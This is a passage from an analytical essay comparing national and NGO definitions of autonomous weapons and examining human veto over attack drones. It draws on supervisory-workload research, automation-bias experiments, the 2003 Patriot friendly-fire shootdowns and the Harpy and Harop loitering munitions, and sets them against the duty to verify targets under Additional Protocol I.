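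Lord Browne complained about this in a debate in April 2024, saying that critics had to guess at the government's approach from NATO's definition, which left words such as "desired", "goals" and "unpredictable" unexplained (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, 2024). The 2022 doctrine was still in force at the end of June 2026, when the Ministry of Defence's web page for *UK Air Power (JDP 0-30)* carried no notice of withdrawal. Britain therefore has a definition of "autonomous" for its air doctrine but has refused to adopt one for autonomous weapons.

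### The Netherlands: an attack nobody can stop

In October 2015 two Dutch advisory bodies, the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) and the Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law (CAVV), published a joint report called *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Need for Meaningful Human Control*. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without human intervention, using criteria people set beforehand. A human must first decide to deploy the weapon, on the understanding that an attack, "once launched, cannot be stopped by human intervention".

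Under the last part of the Dutch definition, a weapon is not autonomous if an operator can call off the attack, however freely the weapon selects its targets. The civil aviation definition is similar in this respect, but the Dutch one also requires the machine to select the target, so a missile that flies to fixed coordinates and cannot be recalled does not qualify.

The advisers did not want to ban everything in this class. They argued that people could still exercise meaningful control in what they called the wider loop, through decisions before launch about the type of target, the choice of weapon and the likely harm to civilians. For example, a commander who launches a munition against radars in an empty desert might meet their standard, even if she cannot recall it.

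It is less clear when an attack counts as launched. Suppose an operator can recall a munition while it circles but not once it begins its dive. The weapon meets the Dutch condition if the attack starts with the dive, because she can no longer stop it, but not if the attack starts when the munition leaves its launcher, because she can then stop it for most of its course.

The Dutch government endorsed the definition in 2016 and used it in a paper to the CCW's expert group in 2017. Its position seems to have changed since. The two advisory bodies returned to the subject in 2021 and distinguished fully from partially autonomous weapons. In July 2022 the Netherlands joined Finland, France, Germany, Norway, Spain and Sweden in a paper that proposed banning lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating other weapons with autonomous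 features. That proposal concerns human control in general, not only the ability to stop an attack already under way. It is unclear whether the government has formally withdrawn the 2015 definition, but the definition is no longer a reliable guide to Dutch policy.

### China: five marks at once

China's position paper to the CCW in April 2018 listed five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon:

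- lethality, meaning a payload sufficient to kill
- autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control during the entire task
- impossibility of termination, meaning that nobody can stop the device once it has started
- indiscriminate effect, meaning that it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets
- evolution, meaning that it learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expect

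A second paper, in July 2022, used essentially the same list to describe what it called unacceptable autonomous weapons. It also described a class of acceptable ones, which may be highly autonomous but stay under human control, comply with the law of war and allow people to suspend them at any time.

Both papers state that such weapons "should include but not be limited to" the five characteristics. The most natural reading is that a weapon must have all five, and perhaps others, to be unacceptable. The phrase could also introduce an open list of warning signs, any one of which might be enough, but that fits less well with the papers' description of the five as basic characteristics of a single kind of weapon.

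If a weapon must have all of these characteristics to fit the definition, almost no weapon does. A weapon that nobody can stop would not qualify if its software stays the same during the flight, and neither would one that learns but attacks only tanks. A developer could also exclude a weapon by adding an off switch, even one that an operator would rarely have time to use.

Some weapons fit neither of the 2022 paper's two classes. For example, a loitering munition that searches for radars, never changes its software and accepts no commands after launch is not "unacceptable", because it lacks at least two of the five characteristics, but it is not "acceptable" either, because nobody can suspend it. Many of the weapons that worry other governments also fit neither class. In April 2018 China's delegation expressed support for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing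 them. A ban based on such a narrow definition would restrict China very little.

### Human Rights Watch: supervision that works

Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity* with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic in November 2012, two days before the first US directive. The report called for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons" and sorted robotic weapons by whether a human was in, on or out of the loop. Its definition of "fully autonomous" covered out-of-the-loop weapons and also on-the-loop weapons whose human supervision was so limited that they were effectively out of the loop.

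This is the only one of the four definitions to deal directly with cases where a human can override the weapon in principle but not in practice. It requires that the supervisor be able to use the veto button, not just have one. But an inspector cannot determine the class by examining the weapon, because the same drone might have effective supervision when one person watches it over open ground and almost none when that person is watching thirty drones over a town. The report set no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of weapons per supervisor.

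Lundgren and Wood group Human Rights Watch with the US Defense Department under the standard definition, citing Human Rights Watch publications from 2018 and 2020. The organization's 2012 wording was a little narrower because it did not count a weapon under close and effective supervision as fully autonomous. The US directive classes such a weapon as autonomous.

### One drone with a stop button

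The tank-hunting drone in the earlier example shows its operator a picture and attacks after twenty seconds unless she stops it. Her stop button works, her link is good and she has only this drone to watch. The drone's software does not change in flight.

Britain's 2017 doctrine would class this drone as automated rather than autonomous, because it follows rules and cannot understand what its commander is trying to achieve. The doctrine would not have counted it as an unmanned aircraft either, since nobody expects to recover it. The present doctrine is more open to interpretation. If the drone uses a trained image model and plans its own search, it might well count as autonomous, but the operator's involvement keeps it from being "fully" autonomous.

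Under the 2015 Dutch definition, the drone is not autonomous because its operator can stop the attack. China would consider it an acceptable weapon if she can halt it at any time and its use complies with the law of war. Human Rights Watch would class it as a supervised weapon if twenty seconds is really enough for her to check the picture and decide.

Now suppose that an enemy jams the link, or that the manufacturer removes the button.

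| Definition | The button works | Jamming blocks the button | There is no button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2017 | Automated | Automated | Automated |
| Netherlands, 2015 | Not autonomous | Unclear | Autonomous |
| China, 2022 | Acceptable, if its use is lawful | Probably neither acceptable nor unacceptable | Neither acceptable nor unacceptable |
| Human Rights Watch, 2012 | Supervised, if she has enough time | Probably fully autonomous | Fully autonomous |

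The Dutch definition gives an unclear result under jamming because it depends on what the commander understands when she deploys the weapon. If she expects the link to hold, she has not launched an attack on the understanding that nobody can stop it, but if she knows that the enemy jams every frequency in the valley, she arguably has. Lundgren and Wood argue that a temporary malfunction should not change a weapon's class, because the rules for that class would then stop applying when something goes wrong. By the same reasoning, a supervised drone should not change class because its link breaks mid-flight. But if the link regularly fails where the army uses the drone, the failure is part of how the weapon normally works, and its class ought to reflect that.

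### The dispute over narrow and broad definitions

Critics say narrow definitions let a government deny that weapons it fields are autonomous. Article 36 made this objection to the British doctrine in 2018. It argued that by reserving the word "autonomous" for what some would call "unicorns on rainbows", Britain risked acquiring weapons that select and engage targets without acceptable human control while still declaring that it had no autonomous weapons.

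Lundgren and Wood agree and want definitions to be "time-neutral", meaning that nobody should write a definition to guarantee that what it defines does not yet exist. They think the old British definition appears to serve the political aim of letting Britain reject autonomous weapons on its own terms.

The objection about the effect is convincing. Promising not to build a machine that may never be possible commits a government to almost nothing, and promising human control added little if the government could keep that promise just by setting a weapon's parameters. The charge of a political motive is weaker, because the ministry adopted the wording in 2010, three years before governments began to discuss such weapons under the CCW, and gave practical reasons for it. Its refusal to change the wording after 2018 is better evidence of such a motive, and in 2024 the government said it feared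 that a definition would lead to a ban.

Lundgren and Wood also criticise a narrow 2022 definition by Taddeo and Blanchard, which requires that an autonomous weapon be able to change its own internal states and allows that it may also change its own rules of operation. Lundgren and Wood reply that no army could test such a weapon well enough to establish that its use would be lawful. A definition like this settles in advance whether autonomous weapons are lawful, because any weapon that meets it is already illegal. The same argument applies more strongly to China's list. A weapon that kills regardless of its target violates the law of war whether or not it is autonomous, so a ban on China's unacceptable class would mostly repeat existing law.

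Those who defend narrow definitions reply that a broad one covers too much. Lundgren and Wood, who do not defend narrow definitions, agree. The standard definition includes anti-radiation missiles and missile interceptors that armed forces have used for decades. Taken literally, it includes combat dogs and perhaps human soldiers, who also select and engage targets without further input. It might also include a chatbot that picks out foreign users of a social network and sends them propaganda. A single set of rules for all of these would be too weak for a drone that hunts people or too strict for a gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a ship.

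That is a poor reason to reject a broad definition, though it is a good reason not to ban everything the definition covers. A definition settles which weapons a rule covers, but the rule can still treat them differently. The US directive, for example, counts a supervised ship-defence gun as autonomous but exempts it from senior review. The British government recognised that the Lords committee was not proposing a ban, but objected to what others would do with the definition. It may have been right to worry, since treaty negotiators do tend to begin with definitions, but a government that objects to a ban can oppose the ban directly.

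Lundgren and Wood propose starting with a broad definition and adding terms as needed. Their base definition covers machine-based weapons that, "if properly functioning", can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. The word "machine-based" excludes dogs and soldiers, and the condition about functioning means that a broken weapon still fits the definition. Lawyers or officials can then specify details such as the level of autonomy, the functions it applies to, whether the weapon attacks people or only equipment, and whether it can move. For example, a rule could be strict for mobile weapons that target people and lenient for fixed ones that target incoming rockets.

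The scheme would make the disagreements easier to see but would not end them, because governments that now argue over the word "autonomous" would instead argue over which added terms should trigger a prohibition. None of the ten refinements that Lundgren and Wood discuss is specifically about a person's power to stop an attack, which the Dutch and Chinese definitions treat as essential. Lundgren and Wood describe their list as incomplete, so one could be added. The drone above would then be classed as an autonomous anti-vehicle weapon that its operator can stop during the twenty seconds after it finds a target, and a version without the button would be classed as one that nobody can stop after launch.

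## Experiments and incidents with a human who can veto

The tank-hunting drone in the earlier example gives its operator twenty seconds to press a stop button. Whether that is long enough depends on how quickly the picture reaches her, what else she is doing and how willing she is to doubt the machine. Researchers have studied these conditions mainly in simulators and surveys. There were also two fatal cases during the 2003 invasion of Iraq in which people could have held their fire but didn't.

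### The time condition

A supervisor can stop a mistaken attack only if four steps fit between the moment the machine selects a target and the moment of impact. Data about the target must reach her, she must notice it, she must judge whether the attack is a mistake, and her order must reach the aircraft while it can still turn away. As an inequality:

d + n + j + s < T

Here d is the time to receive the data, n the time to notice it, j the time to judge it, s the time for the stop order to arrive and take effect, and T the time from selection to impact.

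The following numbers are invented for illustration. A drone flies at 50 metres per second and normally selects a vehicle from 1.5 kilometres away, which makes T 30 seconds. In the last column, it selects the vehicle from only 600 metres away.

| Seconds | She is watching this drone | She is looking at another screen | The drone selects at 600 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the data | 2 | 2 | 2 |
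| Notice it | 3 | 15 | 3 |
| Judge it | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Stop the drone | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 32 | 20 |
| Time to impact | 30 | 30 | 12 |
| Can she stop it? | Yes | No | No |

The drone and its button are the same in all three cases, but the override is practical only in the first. Jamming can also make the override unusable by blocking the stop order. Designers can lengthen T by making the drone wait before it attacks, but the target may drive away in the meantime.

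Average times are a poor guide, because the condition has to hold for each attack. If she needs 20 seconds on average but more than 30 in one case out of ten, she will be too late for one attack in ten. Even with enough time, she may approve the wrong target because the picture is poor or she trusts the software too much.

### One supervisor and many aircraft

The calculation changes when one person supervises several aircraft, since a second request may arrive while she is still dealing with the first. Her workload is the number of aircraft, times the decisions each one needs per minute, times the minutes per decision. Suppose she has 20 aircraft, each of which needs one decision every ten minutes, and each decision takes her 45 seconds:

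20 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 1.5

Two requests arrive each minute and each takes her 45 seconds, so she falls behind. After half an hour, 20 requests are waiting, and a new one would wait 15 minutes for her attention.

The default determines what happens to requests the overloaded supervisor hasn't reached. If the aircraft need her approval, the attacks are late or never happen, and the army misses some targets. If she has only a veto, and each request expires before she reaches it, about a third of the attacks go ahead without any human having looked at them, so no one catches any mistakes among them.

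A workload below 1 can still be too high, because requests don't arrive at even intervals. With 12 aircraft, the workload is 0.9. If requests arrive at random and each takes exactly 45 seconds to handle, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about three minutes and twenty seconds before the operator starts on one. With four aircraft, the average wait is about ten seconds.

Engineers call the largest number of vehicles one person can handle the "fan-out". The simple formula gives 13 aircraft in this example, the most that keeps the load below 1. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) argued in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that such estimates are too high because they leave out waiting. An operator who turns to a new aircraft needs time to work out what it is doing, requests queue up, and sometimes she doesn't realise that an aircraft needs her.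 When they added these delays to a simulation, the predicted capacity fell by up to 67%. It fell by 36% even in a highly automated mode where the operator only had to step in to object, because she was still slow to notice problems. Cuts of that size would reduce the 13 aircraft to about eight, or four in the worst case, although percentages from one simulation may not apply to other aircraft and tasks.

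### Approval and veto in simulators

Human-factors researchers call approval "management by consent" and a veto "management by exception". In 2002, Ruff and colleagues compared both with manual control in a simulated target search, with one operator controlling several remotely operated vehicles. Management by consent had clear performance advantages over the other two. This suggests that people do better when the software does much of the work but has to wait for their approval.

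An experiment from Cummings's group gave a more mixed result. Each operator managed four highly autonomous drones that had to destroy a set list of targets in a limited time. The researchers tried four levels of automated help, at a fast and a slow pace of replanning. Management by exception, the highest level, performed best on several measures, but it also led to drones destroying more friendly targets by mistake.

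The two findings are compatible because speed and the number of targets destroyed are measured separately from the number of friendly targets hit. An army that judged the veto mode by its average score could easily prefer it, even though a few of its errors would be disastrous.

In a later experiment by Cummings and colleagues, operators guided planning software for a network of unmanned vehicles that had to search for, track and neutralise targets. Human guidance improved performance by up to 50%, but made no significant difference to tasks that needed fast and precise calculation. The result supports having people set priorities and question odd results, but it is a reason to doubt any veto that requires them to work faster than the computer.

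Simulators let researchers repeat the same attack under different arrangements, which nobody could do in a war. But simulated mistakes kill nobody, and experiments have to include errors fairly often for researchers to count them, so participants learn to expect them. A real supervisor might see a hundred correct identifications before the first wrong one, and we probably can't infer from simulator results how alert she would be by then.

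### DARPA's field trials

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran the largest field trials. Its OFFSET programme developed tactics for swarms of up to 250 small robots in cities. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) measured the workload of the people in charge during the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. It concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots of different types.

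The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town with the robots in it, and gave orders rather than steering each robot. A typical order was to survey a building. Software then picked suitable vehicles, which planned their own routes. On the main days of the exercise, the team used 81 to 93 real drones and ground vehicles, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones. In the largest deployment, with 140 real vehicles, two commanders worked together.

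Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and a program used these to estimate workload every five seconds. It classed 3.2% of 12,181 estimates as overload, or roughly 32 minutes out of 17 hours. These periods were frequent but short. Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* quotes Adams as saying they lasted "just for a few minutes at a time". Such short periods matter little when the task is to survey a town over several hours, but if a supervisor has 30 seconds to stop an attack, every attack that begins during one may go unchecked.

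The 3.2% is also less exact than it looks. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload with a model of a different task, although the commander's job was largely visual. The noise meter failed during every shift in which they collected data, and they filled the gaps with random values based on the good readings. Only two commanders took part, and both had helped to develop the system since 2017 and used its interface for three to eight hours a week, so an ordinary soldier might find the work much harder.

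The targets are the bigger problem for evaluating a veto. Printed tags stood in for enemies, bombs and civilians, and DARPA had chosen tags that the robots' cameras could read easily. A vehicle looked up the tag's number in a table and responded accordingly, so nobody had to decide whether a blurred shape was a tank or a tractor. The commander could stop a vehicle or end a whole tactic from a menu, but the study did not measure how quickly anyone could stop a mistaken attack. OFFSET is good evidence that one well-trained person can direct about a hundred robots, but it provides hardly any evidence that the same person can check each robot's choice of target.

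An earlier DARPA programme, CODE, tested small teams of cooperating aircraft. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations, one mission commander supervised several aircraft in trials that included flights with communications offline and no satellite navigation. The ability to fly this way is useful to an air force that expects jamming, but it also means that the aircraft could carry on when their commander had no way to stop them.

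### Automation bias

A supervisor with enough time and few aircraft may still defer to the machine. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for relying on automation more than its record justifies. They distinguish errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. A supervisor who lets a wrong attack proceed makes an error with features of both, because the machine misidentified the target and she did nothing to stop the attack.

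Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how advice affects people in a simple military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds, each person had ten or seven seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. In most rounds, a supposed teammate then gave advice, and the person could change their answer. They randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished testing and training, and whether its advice was correct.

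People with a moderate background in AI changed their answers after its advice most often, 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

Switching is an imperfect measure of bias, because someone who switches from a wrong answer to a correct one on advice has done the right thing. The task was also very hard for the participants, who got 53% of the aircraft right in practice, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from a system that has supposedly been tested extensively.

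A second study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were at most 25 years old and had attended university. In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9% of trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. These figures understate the danger when the machine is wrong, because its advice was correct in many of those trials. A statistical model limited to trials with wrong advice put the rates at 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

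The study cannot establish whether military training caused the difference. The cadets volunteered, knew more about AI and were already much better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice compared with the public's 52%. They also took the survey three years after the public did, by which time chatbots had made AI far more familiar.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure is probably much too high, because the "rejections" seem to include people who were right from the start and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues counted only people who switched answers as following the advice, and the 516 cadet trials in their table are about as many as all the easier rounds with an AI adviser.

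But too little trust in an automated system can be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overruled it.

In both surveys, participants formed their own opinion first and had to change it to follow the AI, whereas a drone supervisor with a veto sees the machine's choice first and follows it by doing nothing, which is easier. The experiments may therefore understate automation bias in a veto system, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not test errors of omission. They also cite a review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If that holds for weapons, a better target recognition program would make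 fewer mistakes, but its supervisor would catch a smaller share of them. A draft of the Geneva text in May 2025 called for measures against automation bias.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. It is not a drone, but its crews depend on software to identify what is approaching. During the invasion of Iraq, they shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

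The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait shortly before midnight, Greenwich time, on 22 March 2003. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the screen showed one coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired in self-defence, within their rules of engagement, and killed both men on board the Tornado.

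The Tornado had not replied because its identification system had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. A second type of identification code might have helped, but nobody had loaded it into the Patriot battery's equipment. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and no full picture of the air traffic. The inquiry listed this "autonomous" operation among the causes, by which it meant that the battery was working without a direct connection to its headquarters, not that the machine chose the target.

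The crew had about one minute to decide. The inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. But their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. The time condition may well have been met, since the crew could hold fire without sending a message to a distant aircraft. But they lacked information that contradicted the screen, and they were not in the habit of looking for it.

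On 2 April, eleven days later, two Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, according to The Register (2004). US Central Command concluded that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, Washington Post). Extra reviewers add little protection if they all rely on the same faulty data, which may have happened here.

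The crews could also have considered how likely an Iraqi air attack was. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* quotes Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, who pointed out that the coalition controlled the skies, so almost any aircraft was bound to be American or British. His point applies to the supposed missile too, because anti-radiation missiles are usually launched from aircraft. The inquiry into the Tornado made a similar criticism of the software. Its designers had based the criteria on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, but the inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.

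According to the British account of the Tornado shootdown, the missile crew launched the missile themselves, although the case is sometimes described as a machine firing before anyone could stop it. It is therefore evidence that requiring a person to approve each shot does not ensure independent judgment. Two shootdowns can show how such an error happens but not how often, because inquiries examine the launches that went wrong and rarely the occasions when a crew doubted what the screen showed and saved an aircraft.

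### The case for better interfaces and training

The army could have fixed most of what went wrong in Kuwait by narrowing the criteria, loading the missing codes, waiting for the communications equipment and drilling its crews on false alarms. None of this required faster human reactions. On this view, the shootdowns are a better argument for preparing people properly than for giving up on human control.

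The West Point results offer some evidence that some people adjust their trust in a system to what they know about it. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they heard that it was still in testing. Comparable members of the public changed theirs almost equally often in both cases. Armies can at least tell operators where a program has performed badly.

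Interfaces can also reduce the workload. If a clearer display cut each decision in the 20-aircraft example from 45 seconds to 20, the load would fall from 1.5 to about 0.67. But Kahn and colleagues report that the designs most effective against automation bias make people question the output and verify it independently. That takes time, so a display that lets the operator approve in five seconds may only make it easier for her to agree.

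Training also can't lengthen a 12-second flight or let one person pay as much attention as three. When supervisors have too little time or too many aircraft to watch, commanders have to assign fewer aircraft to each supervisor or make the machine hold its fire until someone answers. The risk of waiting for an answer depends on the mission. If the Patriot crew had waited and the object had been a real missile, they might have died. If a loitering munition circles for another minute, the worst result is usually a missed target, so lack of time is a much weaker reason for firing without an answer for most attack drones than for air defence.

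An army that relies on a human veto could test it in exercises by adding false targets to the display, rarely enough that operators don't expect them, and counting how many of the resulting attacks they stop in time. The US directive requires realistic tests but doesn't specify how many such attacks operators must stop. The trial would have to match the number of aircraft, shift length and data link quality that operators will have in the field, because a person who can veto attacks reliably when rested and supervising one drone may fail when supervising twelve at the end of a night shift.

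## Harpy and Harop: two loitering munitions, with and without a human in the attack

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) sells two loitering munitions, Harpy and Harop, that differ in how much control an operator has over the attack. Harpy searches for radars and attacks them without an operator's approval. Harop carries a camera, and an operator watches its video, picks the target and can call off the attack.

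Israel developed Harpy after its 1982 war in Lebanon, where it had used decoy drones and anti-radiation missiles against air defences with great success. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that Germany, Britain and the United States later began developing loitering munitions that could attack autonomously, but cancelled all of them. The reasons included cost, technical problems and controversy over letting a weapon find its own targets. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon that it could not control at all times.

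### How Harpy attacks

Before launch, the crew programs an area in which Harpy may attack. According to IAI, they don't need to know where any radar is. The munition launches from a canister on a truck or ship, flies to the area and circles there. It can stay in the air for up to nine hours. Its seeker is a radio receiver that picks up radar emissions, and its software compares each one with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars. When it finds a match, Harpy homes in on the signal and dives.

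Watts and Bode (2023) explain in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* that Harpy breaks off its dive and resumes circling if the radar stops transmitting. This automatic abort is another fixed rule, not a human override. The enemy's radar crew can interrupt the attack by switching off the radar, even though the crew that launched the munition may have no way to stop it.

IAI's sales brochure *HARPY* (2025) describes the weapon as "fully autonomous and independent" and "fire and forget", and doesn't mention any way for an operator to abort. But the brochure is weak evidence about every Harpy ever built, and Watts and Bode found reports that IAI had worked on a data link for designating targets remotely. The rest of this section treats Harpy as IAI advertises it and assumes that nobody can recall it.

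### How Harop attacks

According to FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, IAI developed the larger Harop from Harpy and added a camera and a satellite link so that an operator can select targets while the drone circles. The camera works in visible light and infrared, so Harop can attack targets that emit no radar signal, such as tanks, command posts and supply depots.

Harop flies itself to a holding area. The operator then sends it towards a possible target, studies the video and selects what to attack. Harop tracks the target and dives on it. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that operators of loitering munitions used this way could abort the attack until a few seconds before impact. They could then order the munition to destroy itself, resume circling or, with some models, return to base.

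IAI's *HAROP* brochure (2025) is less clear about who does what. It says the munition finds and identifies targets and plans its own attack route, while a remote "human-in-the-loop" mission control supervises it and may abort. A human who supervises and can abort would normally be described as on the loop. But the brochure also lists "man-in-the-loop attack", and in an older IAI description, quoted by Watts and Bode, the operator selects the target on the video. Most likely, Harop's software can search and plan, but a person picks the target.

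### Which modes each one has

Writers often treat Harpy and Harop as one weapon. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), a careful legal paper, lists "Harpy and HAROP" together in a footnote as systems similar to the Phalanx gun, although its main text uses only Harpy as the example of a weapon that selects targets. Some people call Harop "Harpy 2" because the two use similar launch canisters and control stations.

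Sources also disagree about whether Harop can attack without human control. Boulanin and Verbruggen wrote in 2017 that Harop and an upgraded Harpy, the Harpy NG, each had a human-in-the-loop mode and a fully autonomous mode, apparently reserved for attacks on air defences. Several analysts cited by Watts and Bode describe Harop as homing in on radars without human help. But when IAI (2017) presented a naval Harop in September of that year, it described Harpy and Harpy NG as autonomous and Harop as a camera-guided weapon with a man in the loop.

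IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) supports the company's account of Harop by describing the Mini Harpy as the only loitering munition with both a camera and an anti-radiation seeker. If so, today's Harop, which has a camera, has no anti-radiation seeker and cannot home in on radar signals as Harpy does. An earlier Harop, or one built for a particular customer, might have had one. A manufacturer also has commercial reasons to emphasise human control, but IAI does not seem to avoid the word "autonomous", since it advertises Harpy as fully autonomous.

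The Mini Harpy probably adds to the confusion, since IAI offers it with or without human control of the attack and it therefore can't be classified by name alone. When its radar seeker detects a target, it can point its camera there so that an operator can inspect the target and approve the attack.

A weapon's capabilities also don't show how armies have used it. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, say it is unclear whether anyone has fielded Harpy in an autonomous mode. Azerbaijan used Harop against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, and an Armenian spokesman said that one hit a bus carrying military volunteers and killed seven. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that Azerbaijan's forces reportedly used the human-in-the-loop mode. If so, a person, not the munition, selected the bus as a target.

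### Three definitions, two aircraft

Harpy is an autonomous weapon under the US directive because it selects and engages radars without further input from an operator. It is not operator-supervised, since nobody can step in. Harop is semi-autonomous as long as an operator selects each target. If Boulanin and Verbruggen are right about a second mode, a Harop with that mode would also be an autonomous weapon. Its abort button would make it operator-supervised, but it would still be autonomous.

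Harpy meets both conditions of the 2015 Dutch definition, since it selects its target and nobody can stop the attack. Harop meets neither condition in its advertised mode. Even if it chose its own radar targets, it would still fall outside the definition if an operator could abort the attack.

Harpy falls between China's two classes, like the radar-hunting munition in the earlier example. Harop would be acceptable if used lawfully, although it may not strictly meet the "at any time" standard because its operator cannot abort an attack in the last few seconds.

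| Definition | Harpy, without recall | Harop, operator selects | Harop, if it has an autonomous mode with abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | Autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Netherlands, 2015 | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| China, 2022 | Neither acceptable nor unacceptable | Acceptable, if its use is lawful | Acceptable, if its use is lawful |

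### Who selected the radar?

All these classifications assume that Harpy selects its own targets. Someone could object that the crew already selects them by choosing the area and the type of radar.

Schmitt and Thurnher's *Out of the Loop* (2013) supports this objection. The two lawyers, then at the US Naval War College, defined semi-autonomous weapons as those that engage "specific targets or categories of targets" that an operator selects. A model of air-defence radar is a category, so Harpy could be semi-autonomous under this definition. They also wrote that no fully autonomous weapon had gone beyond the design stage, although Israel had developed Harpy about two decades earlier. Either they did not count a weapon like Harpy as fully autonomous, or they overlooked it.

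However, they accept that even a fully autonomous weapon needs someone to program its parameters and decide to send it somewhere. If programming those parameters counts as selecting a category of targets, most weapons they would call fully autonomous would be semi-autonomous under their wording.

Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, instead treats selection as a process. Armed forces start with many possible targets and narrow them down in stages, by setting criteria, gathering and checking intelligence, and approving particular attacks. With Harpy, people carry out the early stages by deciding that hostile radars are legitimate targets and describing their signals. The munition carries out the last stage when it finds a particular radar and commits to attacking it. A missile fired at a radar that the crew has already identified may use similar electronics, but in Sari's view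 it does not select a target, because it only improves its aim at one that someone else chose. If the crew instead lets the missile attack any radar of that type in a wide area, the missile starts to resemble Harpy.

Suppose a crew sends Harpy to search an area of ten kilometres by ten for one model of radar. The area contains two of these radars, but the crew doesn't know about either. One is on a bare hill, and the other is beside a hospital, close enough for the explosion to injure patients.

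Before launch, the Harpy crew could not have said which radar it had selected, because it didn't know that either one existed. Harpy may attack whichever radar transmits first, or follow a preset order of priority, but the crew's instructions are the same whether the munition flies to the hill or to the hospital. Someone could argue that the crew selected both radars, since it was willing to destroy any radar of that model in the area. An artillery commander who shells a trench doesn't choose which soldier each shell will hit either, but does choose the trench.

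When an attacker can choose between military targets that offer a similar advantage, Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires choosing the one likely to endanger civilians least. If the two radars are equally important, the attacker should choose the one on the hill over the one next to the hospital. Harpy cannot make that comparison, because the radar signal its seeker detects contains no information about nearby buildings. A Harop operator might see the hospital on the video and send the munition to the hill instead.

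It is therefore more accurate to say that the crew selects a category and Harpy selects the target. The US directive makes the same distinction by not counting a type of target as a specific group, as does a June 2026 draft of the Geneva text. The opposing answer is right about responsibility, because the crew chose to launch a weapon that could hit either radar and should answer for that choice, even though it did not choose between them.

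### The duty to verify a target

The second paragraph of Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military objectives and that the Protocol does not forbid attacking them. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the Protocol, but Sari notes that the duty to verify is also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined.

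Sari divides verification into four tasks:

- gathering information about the possible target
- judging how reliable that information is
- deciding whether the target is a military objective in law
- confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that the earlier steps were about

The last task, verification, matters most for Harpy because the duty concerns a particular object. A commander may know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the shape on a sensor is a launcher or a lorry. Verification must also continue until the attack. Sari cites the British military manual's example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit moves out.

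The diplomats who negotiated the Protocol required attackers to do what is practicable in the circumstances to ensure that a target is military, and rejected an absolute duty to ensure it. Governments still disagree about how sure an attacker must be. According to Sari, Norway requires that the target be more likely lawful than not, France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires an honest belief held in good faith.

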